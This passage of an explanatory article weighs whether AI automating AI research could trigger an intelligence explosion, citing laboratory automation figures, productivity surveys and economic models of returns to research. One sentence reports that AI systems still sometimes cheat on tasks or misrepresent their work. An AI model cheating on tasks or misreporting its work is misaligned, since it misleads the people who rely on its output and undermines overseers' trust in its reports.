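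Managers' answers might not help much. Under the formula above, twice the researchers would produce 1.33 times the output. If researchers and chips were perfect substitutes, the figure would be 1.5. Few managers could judge such a small difference, even though output has a ceiling only in the first case. Asking about a hundred times as many researchers would separate the cases clearly, but no manager has experience of such an increase.

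Training takes time as well as chips. Chan and colleagues note that a large run can last three months or more, so each round of improvement could take months if it required a new model. AI researchers could shorten the wait by making training more efficient, or by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training. But a laboratory that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a more capable model.

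### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Most of this debate began before AI did much AI research. Chan and colleagues report that by 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By August 2026, AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

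To get the second figure, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 types of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli points out that the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. Anthropic says it used its own models to make them. A count of automated tasks also doesn't measure how much faster research goes, and code is a particularly poor guide to that, as the GitHub data showed.

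Estimates of how much AI speeds up work rely mostly on people's impressions. Technical workers told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview.

There is better evidence that AI is improving at research judgement. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But Chan and colleagues add that AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

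*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to turn such figures into a test. The question is whether better AI raises research effort by enough to produce a still larger improvement next time. The paper multiplies three quantities:

- the returns to research, which it puts at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year
- the percentage by which research effort rises when the leading model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
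- the response of the index to better software, which it puts at about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product of the two quantities is above 1. Since the first is 6.5, the second must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% more research for each point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If researchers had become four times as productive since then, their productivity would have grown by about 9% per point, compounded. Growth of 15% per point would have required them to become more than nine times as productive. The paper concludes that the feedback was too weak to sustain an acceleration but was probably getting stronger.

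The true figure for that period may be even lower than 9%, because the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate and human labour is only one of the inputs to research. But the threshold is uncertain too. The paper cites one estimate that all software improvements together are worth a tenfold gain each year. If research inputs still tripled, returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7% a point, which the 9% would exceed. But inputs may also have more than tripled, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is useful for showing which numbers matter, but we can't tell from it whether the laboratories are above or below the threshold.

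Tadepalli objects to treating AI progress as a growing number of identical workers, since no number of first-year computer-science students would equal Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to improve quickly enough in two ways. It must become able to do more kinds of task, because otherwise the people doing the remaining tasks slow progress. It must also become more efficient, so that fixed hardware can run more of it, because otherwise the same amount of AI labour is spread more thinly as the range of tasks grows.

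He calculates separate returns for efficiency and for the range of tasks AI can do, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, he compares a gain of about 2.5-fold a year with growth of about 2.4-fold in laboratory staff, and gets a return of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. For the range of tasks, he uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and gets 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

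When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that the data are too poor to treat this as the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even when both returns are above 1.

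Chan and colleagues are more confident. They write that the evidence is preliminary and mixed but suggests that AI could overcome the obstacles. They estimate that one leading company's hardware could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. However, their agreement with earlier work isn't independent confirmation, because Davidson and Eth are coauthors, the values of r come from Ho and Whitfill, and the claim that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but is probably approaching it, relies on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Most of the literature also relies on a handful of datasets.

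Even a real acceleration might not last. AI helps most with research whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one. Making that one a million times as efficient would make training as a whole only twice as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls these temporary accelerations growth spurts. They could look just like the start of an explosion until the other process used nearly all the computation. Some of the easiest targets also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs a calculation already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed.
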